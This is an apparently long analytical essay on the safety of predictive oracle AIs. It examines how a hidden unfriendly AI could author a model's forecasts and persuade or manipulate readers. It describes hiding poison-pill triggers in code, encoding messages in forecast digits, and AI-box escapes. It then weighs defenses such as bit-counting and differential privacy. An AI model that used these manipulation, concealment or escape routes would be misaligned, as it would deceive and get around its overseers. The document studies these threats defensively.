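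That conclusion is too strong for short forecasts and applies fully only to those that reach into the period when an unfriendly AI is likely. Suppose the chance of an unfriendly AI is 1% over the next year and 40% over the next twenty. A forecast of next year's research then has a 99% chance of being safe, and it might help people reduce the 40% risk. But a year of ordinary research may not be enough to help. If people ask for a breakthrough instead, the chance that an unfriendly AI wrote the forecast rises above 1% by Bayes' rule, because a breakthrough is more likely if such an AI exists.

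### Predicting worlds without advanced AI

As their main remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose having the model predict what people would write in a world where nobody has built a powerful AI. The prompt could include news of a disaster that destroyed the factories making computer chips, a collapse in supply chains or a long slump in AI research. They even consider a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for many years. The events only have to be plausible enough for the model to treat the news as true.

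An AI that already exists in secret could fake any of this news, which limits how far the remedy can go. Let b be the probability that the model gives to such an AI existing now, and q the probability of seeing everything in the prompt if there is no such AI. If the AI would certainly arrange for the camera to record what the prompt describes, the probability that it is behind the text is

b / (b + (1 − b) × q).

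If b is 0.1% and the prompt describes something with a probability of 1%, the result is about 9%. The result rises to 50% if that probability is 0.1%, and to 91% if it is 0.01%. Adding more reassuring news can therefore make matters worse, because each detail makes the whole story less probable. For example, a war followed by a brilliant solution to alignment is less probable than either alone.

The assumption that the AI would certainly arrange the evidence is pessimistic. If only one such AI in a hundred would do so, the danger point falls by a factor of a hundred. However, the relevant probabilities are the model's, which its users may not know. A model with an excellent grasp of international politics might assign nuclear war a far lower probability than they do. Uncertainty about what rival laboratories are doing could also make b quite high by the time anybody has a model this capable.

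The same problem affects attempts to turn a language model into a counterfactual oracle by prompting it. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle learned from real erasures, but a prompted model only receives a report that the random draw came out in favor of hiding the answer. If the draw comes out that way 1% of the time, and an AI in control would always fake the report, then the report multiplies the odds that such an AI is in control by a hundred. Hubinger and colleagues still prefer a random draw to a prompt in which people ignore a powerful predictor's answers, because ignoring them would be so odd that a takeover might be the best explanation.

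Using the past lowers b. A model trained only on text from before a certain date would estimate the chance that a superintelligence existed then, which should be smaller, but it would lack all the newer data. If developers include the newer data but ask about an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the training data already contains evidence that no such war took place, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

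Hubinger and colleagues are undecided on whether a model should predict future worlds or alternative versions of the present. The present contains fewer powerful AIs, but nobody in it could plausibly do the work people want. A solution to alignment would be more surprising today than in thirty years, so it would be stronger evidence of a hidden AI. Developers could filter out the training data that makes such an event look implausible, but the model might then learn to predict the effects of the filter.

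Developers could gain more control over which world the model predicts by labeling every training document with its date and web address. A prompt could then specify a post from a particular site in a particular year, which would make the model less likely to treat it as a present-day parody of a future post. The labels are still only observations, however, and an AI could forge them or control the site. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, since false ones could teach the model that labels are unreliable. Labels that work well would also make the model's predictions of the future more accurate, including its predictions of any unfriendly AI.

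Another option is to accept that the author may be an AI and try to make it friendly. The prompt could describe a world in which every major laboratory uses a trusted method of building AI and cooperates closely on testing. But writing that prompt requires a good idea of which methods to trust, and anyone who has one could consider building the AI directly. Hubinger and colleagues see this kind of prompt mainly as a backup in case the attempt to exclude AIs fails.

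Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that the text it predicts is never written by an AI. A single missed document would be evidence against this. Even with perfect filtering, an AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Predicting text from a secured forum has the same weakness.

Short forecasts become more useful if people divide a problem into parts and ask for each part separately. They should not feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight is even more suspicious than the original request. Each additional forecast is also another chance of a hostile one, as with the fifty sampled notes. Hubinger and colleagues point out an exception, which arises when the users are unsure whether unfriendly AIs are likely but the model's predictions leave no uncertainty either way.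 The answers are then either all hostile or all human, so drawing more of them adds no risk.

The most modest remedy is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ordering prompts from the most probable work to the least, and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Going further adds risk without benefit, because the answers are already as good as the model can produce. They hope this would still allow work that a large, talented group of people could do in several years. An AI is the only plausible author of work beyond any human group's ability, whatever the prompt.

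A model might also predict a hostile author when nobody has asked for unusually good work. Christiano argued this for Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One short program might describe a simple universe whose inhabitants know that such predictors exist. They could reproduce our data exactly until a prediction mattered, then substitute a message. If that program were twenty bits shorter than the one describing our own physics and the position of our cameras, it would start with about a million times the weight, and no past data could count against it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a future AI runs many simulations of the predictor to influence its predictions. Prompts can't exclude this, because a simulation can contain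 anything a prompt describes. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that predicts what particular physical cameras record, and they think people would need to look inside a model to be confident that it does this. It is unclear how far any of this applies to real networks, which do not search through all programs and gain nothing in training from considering simulations. A network that had learned a very general search for explanations might still consider them.

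### What GPT-3.5 did with future dates

A model can produce a message from a future AI only if it really predicts the future. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly didn't. When asked for a text from a later year, GPT-3.5 tended to write as somebody living in the present, using "today" to mean the present rather than that year. It often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates.

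The pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again when the date was changed to 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and a report of Democratic success in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when no midterms are held. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only weakly that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They originally included an example where a future date seemed to improve an answer, but removed it after further tests left them unconvinced that the effect was real.

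These observations concern models that are long out of date, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that training could change the behavior. One way is to train the model on documents in date order, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has seen. The model would still have to generalize from short gaps in time to long ones.

### Whether assistants are still predictors

Most people now use models that were trained further after pre-training, including with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. If this further training amounts to conditioning the original predictor, the analysis above still applies. If it produces something else, Hubinger and colleagues say that none of their methods for making prediction safe would apply.

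Marks and colleagues defend a position close to the first. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence that much of the predictor survives this later training, they describe giving Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format. The model continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, rather than writing a poem.

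They nevertheless think it is somewhat too strong to say that further training is just conditioning, and one of their experiments shows why. A text in the user's voice described a coin toss that would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to solve a simple probability problem or plan the poisoning of a city's water. The text broke off just before the result. The model gave "heads", which meant the harmless task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. The preference for the better task persisted across fifty versions, including ones that swapped the two sides of the coin. The underlying pre-trained model usually gave each side about 50%.

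A faithful predictor has no reason to favor either side of a fair coin, but after further training, the model's forecast leaned towards the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think this or their other observations settle where a model's goals come from. This bias is still a practical problem for anyone hoping to use such a model as an oracle, because a forecast may reflect the forecasting system's preferences as well as the predicted author's.

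Hubinger returned to the subject in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks experience has supported the view that pre-training produces predictors. Early in 2024 he put the chance that scaling up pre-training would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%, and he now puts it at 1–5%. He was more worried about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, and in 2024 gave it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Enough of that training might create an agent with lasting goals of its own. He believed that developers had not yet done much of it. Marks and colleagues report that their account still predicted behavior well through 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. Both think much heavier training could change this.

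Hubinger still has a version of the 2023 worry that doesn't depend on the prompt. A weak model imitates a real superintelligence badly, so training favors simpler characters, such as the AIs of fiction. As the model improves, its predictions of how real superintelligent AIs would behave become good enough to score well, and training may start to select those characters instead. Some of them would be misaligned, and much better at hiding it than a fictional villain. The resulting model could predict what a hostile AI would write in every conversation, even though no user had asked for superhuman work.

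### Training on text about misaligned AIs

If a model's idea of an AI author comes from its training text, changing that text should change how the model acts when told that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Each was pre-trained on about 500 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion of higher-quality text. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

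The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before the models had any training as assistants.

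| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make these models choose worse, since filtering it out helped on both sets of questions. Extra stories of misaligned AIs had a small effect and stories of aligned AIs had a much larger one, but only the larger effect extended to the held-back questions.

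Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training. Most of the benefit of the stories about aligned AIs remained when they were added only in the last 1% of pre-training.

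Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and Tice and colleagues didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on. They also couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation, and their experiment didn't involve an AI trying to reach a reader. The experiment does show that developers can change which kind of AI a model predicts, much as Hubinger and colleagues hoped to do by describing a world of friendly AIs in the prompt. It is doubtful that this would work on a much stronger predictor. Better stories will change the output of a model that imitates the AIs it has read about, but a model that estimates how real future AIs will behave should give little weight to stories that a developer wrote to influence it.

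## What a hostile message could do to its readers

A hostile author inside a forecast can affect the present only through the people who read the text. It can't move money, run programs or threaten anyone here, and if nobody reads the text, nothing happens. (Software that automatically runs whatever it receives counts as a reader for this purpose.)

Reading is the dangerous step because people can't judge whether to believe a message until they have read it, and by then it may have affected their judgment. They also asked for the message because they hoped to act on it, so even if they resolve to ignore anything suspicious, they still have a strong reason to find it acceptable.

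### How a text could do harm

The most familiar worry is persuasion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early analysis of confined AIs, points out that a superintelligent AI could offer its readers a world without poverty, disease or death, so altruism would not protect them. The AI could also exploit rivalries among them and tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses.

A hostile message could also argue for things other than releasing an AI. In an online discussion of what might go wrong if a very capable language model wrote about AI safety, one commenter imagined a compelling case for the false conclusion that friendly AI is impossible, and an extraordinarily good argument that the first team to build a powerful AI should keep the benefits to itself. The commenter hoped that people could test a doubtful post by asking the same model for a counterargument. That would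 help with an honest mistake, but if a hostile AI wrote the post, it may well write the counterargument too.

How many readers the message's author has to convince depends on the group's rules. Suppose each of ten readers independently has a 5% chance of believing the message. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one believes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If six have to agree, the chance is about three in a million. The true chance of convincing six would be higher, because the first reader convinced will try to persuade the others.

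A hostile author can also fill a note with true and useful content so that readers trust it enough to take one harmful step. Suppose the note contains a hundred recommendations, 99 of them excellent and one harmful. Readers who test twenty at random will miss the harmful one 80% of the time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends testing a random selection of an oracle's answers, chosen after it has given them. If a thousand answers pass, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% are bad. But about thirty of 10,000 answers could still be bad, and a hostile author may need only one of them to be acted on.

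Correct answers are also no evidence about who wrote the note if a hostile AI would have included them too. A reader who thought there was a 1% chance that the author was hostile before checking the lottery numbers should still think so afterwards, though winning the lottery would probably make them trust the author more.

Readers who distrust every argument in a message may still want to use a design or program it contains. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". A program could pass every test its users run and still behave differently on an input they didn't try. If a particular 64-bit number triggers the hidden function, a trillion random tests have only about a one in 18 million chance of finding it. Inspecting the code might work better, but the AI can make it hard to understand, and even a formal proof can carry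 hidden content.

The unexamined digits of a forecast, which carried the message in several earlier examples, can hold very little. If a forecast has fifteen significant digits and people need only four, the other eleven can encode about seven letters, far too few to describe an AI. Rounding the forecast to four digits removes them. Long documents can hide much more. But hidden content can't persuade people who never notice it, so it has an effect only if somebody looks for it or a machine processes it.

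Finally, advice can come true because people follow it, like the self-confirming forecasts described above. If the group gives all its money to the research project that the note names as the future winner, that project will probably produce the best results, and the group will trust the next note more. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project for comparison, much as William_S's contest entry tested a random criticism. But the comparison doesn't show what the recommended project will eventually produce, so a project that leads efficiently to a dangerous AI would pass easily.

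### What each route allows the author to write

When an unfriendly AI writes the note that the oracle is predicting, scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't limit what the AI can write. The AI could write that Paris is in Spain, and an oracle that reproduced this would get a perfect score. The AI still has to keep to the size limit and, if the scoring machine rewards similarity, stay close to what people would have written. Otherwise, the note needs to be plausible only where that helps the AI influence its readers.

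Such an AI may also know its readers very well. In the erasure world, it exists alongside the same people a week later. It can read their mail, question them, and test drafts on them until one works. The group expects a note from itself, so the AI can pose as the group by writing in its style and mentioning things that only its members would know. A password agreed in advance wouldn't help, since the AI could get it from anyone who remembers it.

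However, the AI needs a text that the oracle can predict, and a draft that depends on the results of hundreds of trials is hard to predict. A weaker oracle might produce something that reads like the result of such trials but doesn't have the same effect. The people the AI studies also differ slightly from today's readers, because they never saw the answer and have lived through a takeover.

An oracle that helps the AI in exchange for a reward, as in Armstrong's version, has less freedom. Its users asked for something specific, such as a share price, and will discard a number that looks absurd. The answer therefore has to look like an honest forecast, so the message has to be hidden mainly in the unimportant details.

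This restriction is much looser when the answer is long prose. A participant in the discussion of language models described a "plausibility space", the range of arguments that readers will accept. A system with hidden aims has to stay inside it, but on many questions people will accept good arguments for either side, so the system can argue for whichever side suits its aims.

### The AI-box role-plays

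The best-known evidence that words alone could free an AI comes from games that Eliezer Yudkowsky played in the early 2000s. He acted as an AI confined to a box, and a volunteer acted as the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for not letting him out. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he talked his way out in three of five games.

Unlike the participants in most later experiments, the gatekeepers knew what Yudkowsky was trying to make them do, but the games are otherwise weak evidence. Three wins in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and all five games involved the same unusually motivated player. A gatekeeper who gave in lost $10, but no AI was actually released. Yudkowsky could also answer each objection as it came up, which someone writing a note can't do.

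### What recent experiments measured

Researchers now have much better data on ordinary persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to change their opinion, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The median policy conversation lasted 14 minutes.

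| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

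In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and it was about as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants largely could not tell the two apart.

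A hostile message can contain as many claims as its author likes, and readers don't have to wait for it to be typed. But at human length and speed, the AIs were only as persuasive as well-prepared people, so they showed no sign of knowing special words that overcome resistance. Short answers therefore give some protection against this kind of persuasion.

### How much a fixed text loses

A note can't reply to its readers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this weakens persuasion by giving some participants a 200-word message to read instead of a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The messages still had an effect of roughly seven points, about two-thirds that of the conversations or slightly more. Some of the gap may come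 from the messages being short, so the lack of replies alone might account for less of it.

Older studies of single messages found similar or weaker effects. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found an average shift of 5.77 points, and the largest models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which AI-written messages changed opinions by only 2–4%, about as much as human-written ones.

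The 2025 experiments also roughly tested whether knowing about the reader makes a message more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, and others were also trained on nine personal details such as age and political party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. In another test, a second model predicted how each of at least twelve possible replies would change the participant's opinion, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added about 2.3 points for open-source models and 0.6 for leading commercial ones.

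These gains are small, which should count against the idea that a well-informed author can easily find the right words for anybody. But nine personal details reveal far less about somebody than full access to their mail would, and predicting statistically how strangers will react is a poor substitute for testing drafts on the readers themselves.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. But the trend might not hold for a superintelligence, because all the models in the experiment used the same familiar ways of arguing.

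### From changed opinions to dangerous acts

An author who wants readers to build something must persuade them to act as well as to agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations averaging about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

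Of the approaches tested, giving people information about the issue changed their opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine several techniques increased signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

That last result is worrying for anyone who plans to read an oracle's note. A team working on friendly AI already wants to build an AI, so a hostile author would only have to persuade its members that the time had come and that the proposed design was the right one.

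Warning signs in a message may not help its readers much. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. They instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative techniques, and gave others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive. The model could change both beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't reliably predict its success, so a message with few obvious tricks isn't necessarily safer. The results also varied by topic and country, so they may not apply to a team of AI researchers.

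The effects of persuasion also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their opinion experiments, after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. This fading doesn't help if a hostile message leads to an irreversible act within days, but readers who need eleven months to build the AI have time to reconsider.

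None of these experiments comes close to testing whether a text could make a forewarned team build something dangerous. The participants were paid volunteers who could give away only a small sum, and signing a petition takes a minute. In the debater and canvasser experiments, participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, but such a label is a much milder warning than being told the author may want to destroy you.

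### Could one text work on almost anyone?

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that everyone is vulnerable to persuasion by a superintelligence. If an ordinary person can persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence should do far better. The paper compares it to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Most people can think of a few ways such a committee might succeed, and the committee would think of better ones.

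The main weakness in this argument is that intelligence helps an author find the most persuasive text, but doesn't guarantee that any text is persuasive enough. Even a perfect chess player can't win from a hopeless position. An author may be in a similar position if a careful reader has resolved never to build an AI on the advice of a note, particularly if the author gets only one attempt and can't answer objections. So far, the gains in persuasiveness from larger models and personal data have been gradual.

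People have tried only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and human persuaders tell us little about how persuasive the best ones could be. A hostile AI also doesn't need a text that works on everyone. If a hundred groups each read a message from it, and each message has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

The evidence doesn't support the belief that a few paragraphs can make anybody do anything, but it also gives readers little reason to trust their own resistance. Designs and programs are probably more dangerous than persuasion, because they can do harm without changing the readers' minds. A group that asks an oracle for a better way to build AI will be looking for reasons to use the answer. It could promise not to build anything the message describes, but it would then lose much of what it wanted from the oracle.

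## Learning only a few bits from a prediction that may be hostile

A group worried about hostile text can use an oracle's forecast without reading any of the text. An oracle that forecasts next week's note assigns a probability to every possible text. From those probabilities, a program can compute the answer to one narrow question, such as whether most of the likely notes recommend a certain line of research, then print only that answer and delete the rest. An AI that wrote some of the possible notes can still influence the answer, but the group can work out by how much.

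### Counting bits of influence

One bit of influence is the power to double the probability of a chosen outcome, and k bits can multiply it by at most 2ᵏ.

The limit comes from the length of the list of possible answers. Suppose the printed answer must be one of n, and let X be the outcome that the AI wants. If the group picked its answer from the list at random, the probability of X would be

P(X | random answer) = [P(X | answer 1) + … + P(X | answer n)] / n.

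The sum in brackets is at least as large as its largest term, and that term is the chance of X when the AI chooses the answer that suits it best. Therefore

P(X | AI's choice) ≤ n × P(X | random answer),

and a list of 2ᵏ answers gives the AI at most k bits. For example, suppose that funding a project brings a 2% chance of an unfriendly AI and not funding it brings none. Deciding by coin toss would give a 1% chance, and an AI that controls the answer can double that by making it "yes". If the risk is 1% either way, controlling the answer gains the AI nothing.

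Armstrong counted bits this way for one of his sample questions for *Contest*. The question asks an oracle which of his friends will surprise him most over the next fortnight. He answered the worry that the AI might shape his idea of what counts as surprising by saying that it had only about three bits to do so, since he has few friends it could name.

The bound does not ensure safety if a random answer would already be dangerous. If one of two answers leads to disaster, a coin toss brings disaster half the time, and an AI that controls that single bit can make it certain. The longer the list of possible answers, the rarer disastrous ones must be. With 1,024 possible answers, the AI controls ten bits, so the bound keeps the risk below 1% only if a random answer would be disastrous less than about once in 100,000 times. Even one disastrous answer on the list violates that condition, since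 a random choice would pick it once in 1,024 times.

So counting bits can't replace inspecting the list of possible answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke require. Some of the "low-bandwidth" contest entries have enormous lists. In Wei Dai's winning question about crimes, map coordinates accurate to ten meters would allow about 1.5 trillion places on land, or 40 bits. If that question is safe, it is because searching the wrong place does little harm. Another entry asks which neighborhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster and allows any combination of them. With a thousand neighborhoods to choose from, the answer has a thousand bits, enough to encode a message of about 200 letters.

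One entrant suggested asking an oracle for the smallest number of bits with which a malevolent oracle could seriously harm humanity. The entrant argued that if the oracle would lie about this, nobody should want to read any of its answers. But the operators would have to recognize the lie, and they couldn't, because nothing that happened within the episode would reveal the true number. They couldn't score the answer for the same reason.

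Another entry, apparently by the LessWrong user Gurkenglas, generalizes the bound. The operators set a default probability for every possible answer, and the oracle may raise any of these by at most a factor of c. Any outcome then becomes at most c times as likely as under the defaults, and each doubling of c gives the oracle one more bit. The oracle must prove to a simple checking program that it has stayed within the limit.

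Even when c is 1, the oracle controls one bit, because it can choose whether to answer. Operators who get no answer will be tempted to raise c and try again. The entry calls this disastrous if the oracle can cooperate with itself across episodes, because it can then use each bit to make the operators grant it another. As an example of defaults that may be unsafe from the start, the entry says that a careful team might find a harmless program among all those that predict some sequence well, even if one picked at random would be harmful.

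Even a yes-or-no question has three possible answers if the oracle can stay silent, so the answer can carry about 1.6 bits. If the oracle can also choose among a thousand distinguishable reply times, that adds about ten more bits. A program that prints the reply at a fixed time removes those ten.

### Asking whether "yes" is likely enough

A commenter on Armstrong's analysis of the relay worked out what a one-bit question would do against a future AI. In the example, there is a 1% chance that an unfriendly AI takes over within the month. People in the erasure world will send back only "yes" or "no", depending on whether some line of research has paid off, and the oracle correctly forecasts the probability of "yes". Today's group asks only whether that probability is above 20%.

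Let h be the chance of "yes" if no AI takes over, and u the chance if one does. The oracle's figure is

Y = 0.99h + 0.01u.

The AI can put u anywhere from 0 to 1. If the answer is that Y is above 0.20, h could be lowest when u is 1, so

h > (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.192.

If the answer is that Y is at most 0.20, h could be highest when u is 0, so

h ≤ 0.20 / 0.99 ≈ 0.202.

The commenter rounded these limits to 19% and 21%. The AI can change the answer only if h is between 19.2% and 20.2%. In that range it can choose the answer, but the group is then wrong by less than a percentage point about a figure it only wanted to compare with 20%.

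The strip widens as takeover becomes more likely. For a threshold t and a probability s of takeover, it runs from (t − s)/(1 − s) to t/(1 − s). If s is 10%, an answer of "above 20%" shows only that h is above 11%. If s is 20%, that answer shows nothing, because the AI could produce it even if honest people would never send a "yes".

The commenter says the question gives the AI "a 1% chance of 1 bit". That is right if the group starts with no idea where h lies, because the strip covers about 1% of the range. But it understates the AI's influence if everybody already expects h to be close to 20%, since the AI may then control the answer completely. The operators could avoid this by drawing the threshold at random between 0 and 100% after the oracle makes its forecast. The answer is then "above" with probability exactly Y, which is the same as sampling a single yes-or-no message, and the AI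 writes that message only 1% of the time.

Short messages also remove most of the danger of asking for the most probable message. With free text, the AI's string was nearly always the most probable because people's notes were spread over a trillion possibilities. With only "yes" and "no", an AI that has 1% of the probability can change which answer is more likely only if honest people are split almost evenly.

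The effect on a relay chain is large. Suppose each month has a 1% chance of a takeover if the previous oracle answers are harmless, and an AI that takes over in one month gets to write the sampled message that people read the month before. If the message is free text and always fatal, the chance of an AI rises at every link back, to about 11% after twelve links, and it approaches certainty in a long enough chain. If the message is one bit, it can at most double the 1%, so

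p(earlier month) ≤ 0.01 × [1 + p(later month)].

However long the chain, p never rises above about 1.01%. With six bits, it could rise to about 2.7%. With seven bits, the AI could multiply the 1% by 128, which exceeds 100%, so the bound no longer limits the relay. These figures assume that the risk after a random answer really is 1%, and a badly chosen question could make that risk much higher.

### Hiding the hostile notes in noise

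The same commenter, probably Gurkenglas, had already entered a more ambitious version in *Contest*. The oracle samples a hundred notes, ten of them from unfriendly AIs. Nobody reads the notes. A program answers a question about the whole collection and adds enough randomness to the answer that the ten hostile notes can hardly affect it.

The technique, differential privacy, comes from the protection of personal data. A hospital that answers researchers' questions about its patients can add random noise to each reply, so that the reply would have been almost as likely if any one patient's record had been different. The standard textbook is *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014). A procedure M has the property, at level ε, if for any two lists D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for every possible answer a,

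P(M(D) = a) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = a).

The hospital wants this to protect the patient's privacy. It also protects readers of an oracle, because an author who can't change the answer can't use it to influence them.

In the entry's example, changing one note changes the probability of any answer by at most 1%. Ten hostile notes can therefore change it by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10, which is a seventh of a bit, even if the ten AIs cooperate perfectly.

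The entry suggests asking how many of the notes sound panicked to some very simple text-processing program. Each note can change this count by at most one. To protect the count, the program adds a random number x from a Laplace distribution, whose density is

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|x|/b),

where b is the scale of the noise. Moving the true count by one changes the likelihood of any printed value by a factor of at most e^(1/b), and moving it by ten changes it by at most e^(10/b).

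Keeping each note to 1% requires a b of about 100. On a count that can only run from 0 to 100, that drowns out almost everything. A whole bit for the ten notes together is cheaper. Setting e^(10/b) equal to 2 gives

b = 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4.

The printed count then has a 50% chance of being off by more than 10, a 25% chance of being off by more than 20, and a 12.5% chance of being off by more than 30. It would usually still be accurate enough to distinguish a future in which almost nobody panics from one in which almost everybody does.

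The noise is needed even though ten notes can move the count by at most ten. Without it, an AI that knows the rest of the forecast could choose the exact number within that range that people see. If forty of the ninety honest notes sound panicked, the AI can make the count anything from 40 to 50, which is eleven possible messages, or about 3.5 bits.

It's natural to hope that sampling more notes would make the noise matter less. It doesn't if the hostile share stays the same. The derivation, which isn't in the contest discussion, is short. If m of n notes are hostile and the group allows them k bits, then e^(m/b) = 2ᵏ, so b = m / (k ln 2). Dividing by n, and writing s for the hostile share m/n, gives

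b / n = s / (k ln 2).

The number of notes has dropped out. Ten thousand notes with a thousand hostile ones need noise of scale 1,443, which is the same 14.4% as before. The scale of the noise as a percentage of the number of notes depends only on the hostile share and the allowance:

| Hostile share | 0.1 bit allowed | 1 bit allowed | 3 bits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
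| 1% | 14% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 144% | 14% | 5% |

At a hostile share of 1%, a one-bit allowance costs very little accuracy. At 10%, it spoils all but the crudest questions.

A larger sample reduces ordinary sampling error and makes the number of hostile notes easier to predict. If each of a hundred notes has a 10% chance of being hostile, more than ten will be hostile about 42% of the time. This isn't a serious problem, because the protection weakens gradually. Twenty hostile notes would get two bits, and the chance of more than twenty is below one in a thousand.

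Differential privacy has a better baseline than the bound for short lists, because it compares the AI's choice with the answer that honest notes would have produced instead of with a random answer. If honest notes would almost never lead to a disastrous answer, hostile ones can at most double that tiny risk. But the noise can produce a disastrous answer by itself. Suppose the group will do something irreversible if the printed count is above fifty. Even if no note sounds panicked, noise of scale 14.4 pushes the count past fifty once in 64 times.

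The guarantee also assumes that each note adds either zero or one to the count, but a note that exploited a bug in the program could do much more. That is a good reason to use a crude word counter instead of a language model that judges each note's tone, even though the language model would judge tone better.

### Every question uses up some of the allowance

Once the program has printed a noisy answer, people can use it in any further calculation without giving the AI more influence, but new questions do give it more. By the simplest composition theorem in Dwork and Roth's textbook, the levels of ε add up across questions, and so do the bits. Ten questions at one bit each could multiply the probability of the AI's chosen outcome by 1,024. To keep the total for ten questions to one bit, the noise on each count would need a scale of about 144, when the list has only a hundred notes.

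A finer theorem gives a lower total when operators ask many small questions. By simple addition, a hundred questions at a tenth of a bit each come to ten bits. If the operators accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the theorem lowers the total to about six.

Drawing fresh notes for each question doesn't renew the allowance. A medical researcher who has used up the allowance for one group of patients can recruit others, whose privacy is still intact. But an AI that wrote a tenth of the first hundred notes will also write a tenth of the next hundred, with the same aim. So the allowance has to cover all the questions whose answers could together serve that aim, including questions that other groups ask.

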